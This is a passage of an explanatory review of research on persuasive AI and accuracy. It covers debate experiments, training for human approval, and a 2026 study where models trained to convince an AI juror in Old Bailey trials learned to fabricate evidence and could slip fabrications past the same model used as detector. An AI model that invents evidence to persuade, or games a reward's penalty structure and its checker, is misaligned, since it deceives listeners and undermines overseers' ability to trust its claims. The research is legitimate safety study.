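A truth constraint almost closed the accuracy gap between the two sides of the conspiracy debates, but telling the election models to be truthful did not have the same effect. Such an instruction can stop a model from deliberately inventing evidence, but it can't do much about false claims the model has learned as true. In the conspiracy debates, the constraint also led GPT-4o to abandon some of its arguments, which a model arguing for a mainstream candidate has less reason to do.

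### Earlier experiments with judges

Two studies from 2024 had already shown that training and the format of an argument could have opposite effects on accuracy. Wen and colleagues found that training a model to win human approval made its wrong answers more convincing. Rewarding only correct answers made the model more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. In the reading task, its explanations were generally unconvincing because the reward did not encourage good ones, and judges tended to say they were unsure. Rewarding accuracy alone can therefore produce a model that is right but doesn't persuade. Later work, described below, tried to reward both accuracy and persuasiveness.

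*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that persuasive skill can help people reach the truth if both sides have it. One AI debater argued for each of two answers, and a judge chose between them. Suppose the best arguments for the true and false answers have strengths t and f, the debaters have skill s, and

probability the judge is right = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(t − f))).

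Doubling s from 1 to 2 raises this probability from 73% to 88% if t is one unit greater than f, but lowers it from 27% to 12% if f is one unit greater than t. More persuasive debaters therefore help only if the truth is easier to argue for, which the study's results suggest it was. An AI that argues alone, as the political chatbots of 2025 did, has no opponent to expose its mistakes, so more skill makes it more dangerous whenever it argues for something false.

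### Rewarding persuasion and penalising fabrication

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (October 2026), Wei, Desai and colleagues trained models to persuade and then tried to keep them honest. They used records of 1,221 criminal trials held from 1674 to 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small language model played the prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence. A larger one played the juror and gave its probability of convicting after each of three rounds. In the basic version, the prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the rise in that probability.

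Training on this reward made the models much more persuasive. When the juror started at a 10% chance of convicting, one model's prosecutor initially raised this by 49 percentage points and the other's by 37. After 100 steps of training, both raised it by 86, out of a possible 90. But they also went from fabricating about one claim per trial to more than six. In the trial of a man who had shot someone he mistook for a ghost, the fabrications included a claim that nobody had reported a phantom that night. The fabrication carried over to arguments about houses for sale and nutrition, on which the models had not trained.

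"Fabricated" here means that the evidence list did not support the claim, so some fabrications might happen to be true. Not all of them were lies either, because the prosecutors sometimes judged their own fabrications to be accurate when Wei and colleagues asked about them. Training made the prosecutors worse at spotting a given set of fabrications, and they made more mistakes when asked in the middle of an argument than when asked separately.

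Explaining which strategies were honest helped at first, as did showing the models examples of honest arguments. But much of the improvement disappeared when training rewarded only persuasion. Wei and colleagues therefore changed the reward to

(rise in belief) − 0.3 × (number of kinds of dishonest or coercive strategy used),

plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The 11 penalised strategies included false information, misrepresentation and threats.

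With this penalty and guidance on honest persuasion, the two models used about 55% fewer of these strategies than at the start of training, and still became 26% to 27% more persuasive. When they also learned from honest examples by a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, the strategies fell by 61% in one model and 72% in the other, and persuasiveness rose by 49% and 31% respectively. These gains in persuasiveness were smaller than those from rewarding persuasion alone, which were about 76% in one model and 132% in the other.

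The penalty reduced coercion more than it reduced distortion of the facts. This may be because it was applied once for each kind of strategy, however many false claims the model made. A prosecutor lost 0.3 for six fabrications, the same as for one. If the first fabrication gained more than the penalty took away, the penalty did nothing to discourage more of them. A natural next experiment would be to penalise each false claim.

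Training the models to recognise fabrications made them almost perfect at it, but they still used dishonest strategies about as often as before, because making false claims was still rewarded.

These results may not carry over to human listeners. Fabrication and misrepresentation were among the strategies most strongly associated with changes in the AI juror's belief, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that false claims had an advantage with people. The same Qwen model also played the juror, flagged bad strategies during training and counted them afterwards. A prosecutor could have learned to fabricate in ways that model didn't detect, and the final count would have missed those fabrications.

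### How the conspiracy conversations differ

The differences between these settings could explain why accuracy fell in some but stayed high in the debunking conversations.

| Setting | Is the position true? | Accurate evidence for it | Source of persuasiveness | Accuracy requested or rewarded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debunking | Usually | Plentiful for famous theories | Instruction | Not in 2024, requested in a later experiment |
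| Bunking | Rarely | Limited | Instruction | Requested in one experiment |
| British policies | Often a matter of values | Varies by issue | Instruction, sometimes with selected replies | No |
| Election candidates | A matter of judgement | Possibly uneven | Instruction | Requested |
| Old Bailey trials | Varies by case | A fixed list | Training | Fabrication penalised in some versions |

Researchers randomly assigned which side the AI argued in both the bunking and the election experiments, and its accuracy depended on the side. This was the case in the election experiments even though one candidate can't be called true and the other false.

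Plentiful evidence may protect accuracy, but this is an inference, because Hackenburg and colleagues varied how many facts the AI tried to give, not how many existed. When standard GPT-4o debunked conspiracy theories, 4.5% of its claims scored as false. With the facts prompt, the August 2024 GPT-4o made a similar number of claims about British politics, and 15.6% were inaccurate. This difference fits the inference, but the two studies used different scorers, and the political study set a stricter standard, with a cut-off of 50 instead of 40.

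The effect of optimisation is well tested for politics and for AI jurors, but no published experiment seems to have selected or trained a debunker for persuasiveness and then checked its claims. Such a debunker would probably lose less accuracy than a political persuader, since more of its best arguments are true. But a reward model trained only on belief change would score a hoaxer's invented confession highly if it predicted that the confession would convince people.

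Asking the AI to be accurate seemed to work for bunking but not for the election candidates. Wei and colleagues tested building honesty into the reward, but only with AI listeners. No one has tested whether the same approach could make a debunker more persuasive to people without making it less accurate.
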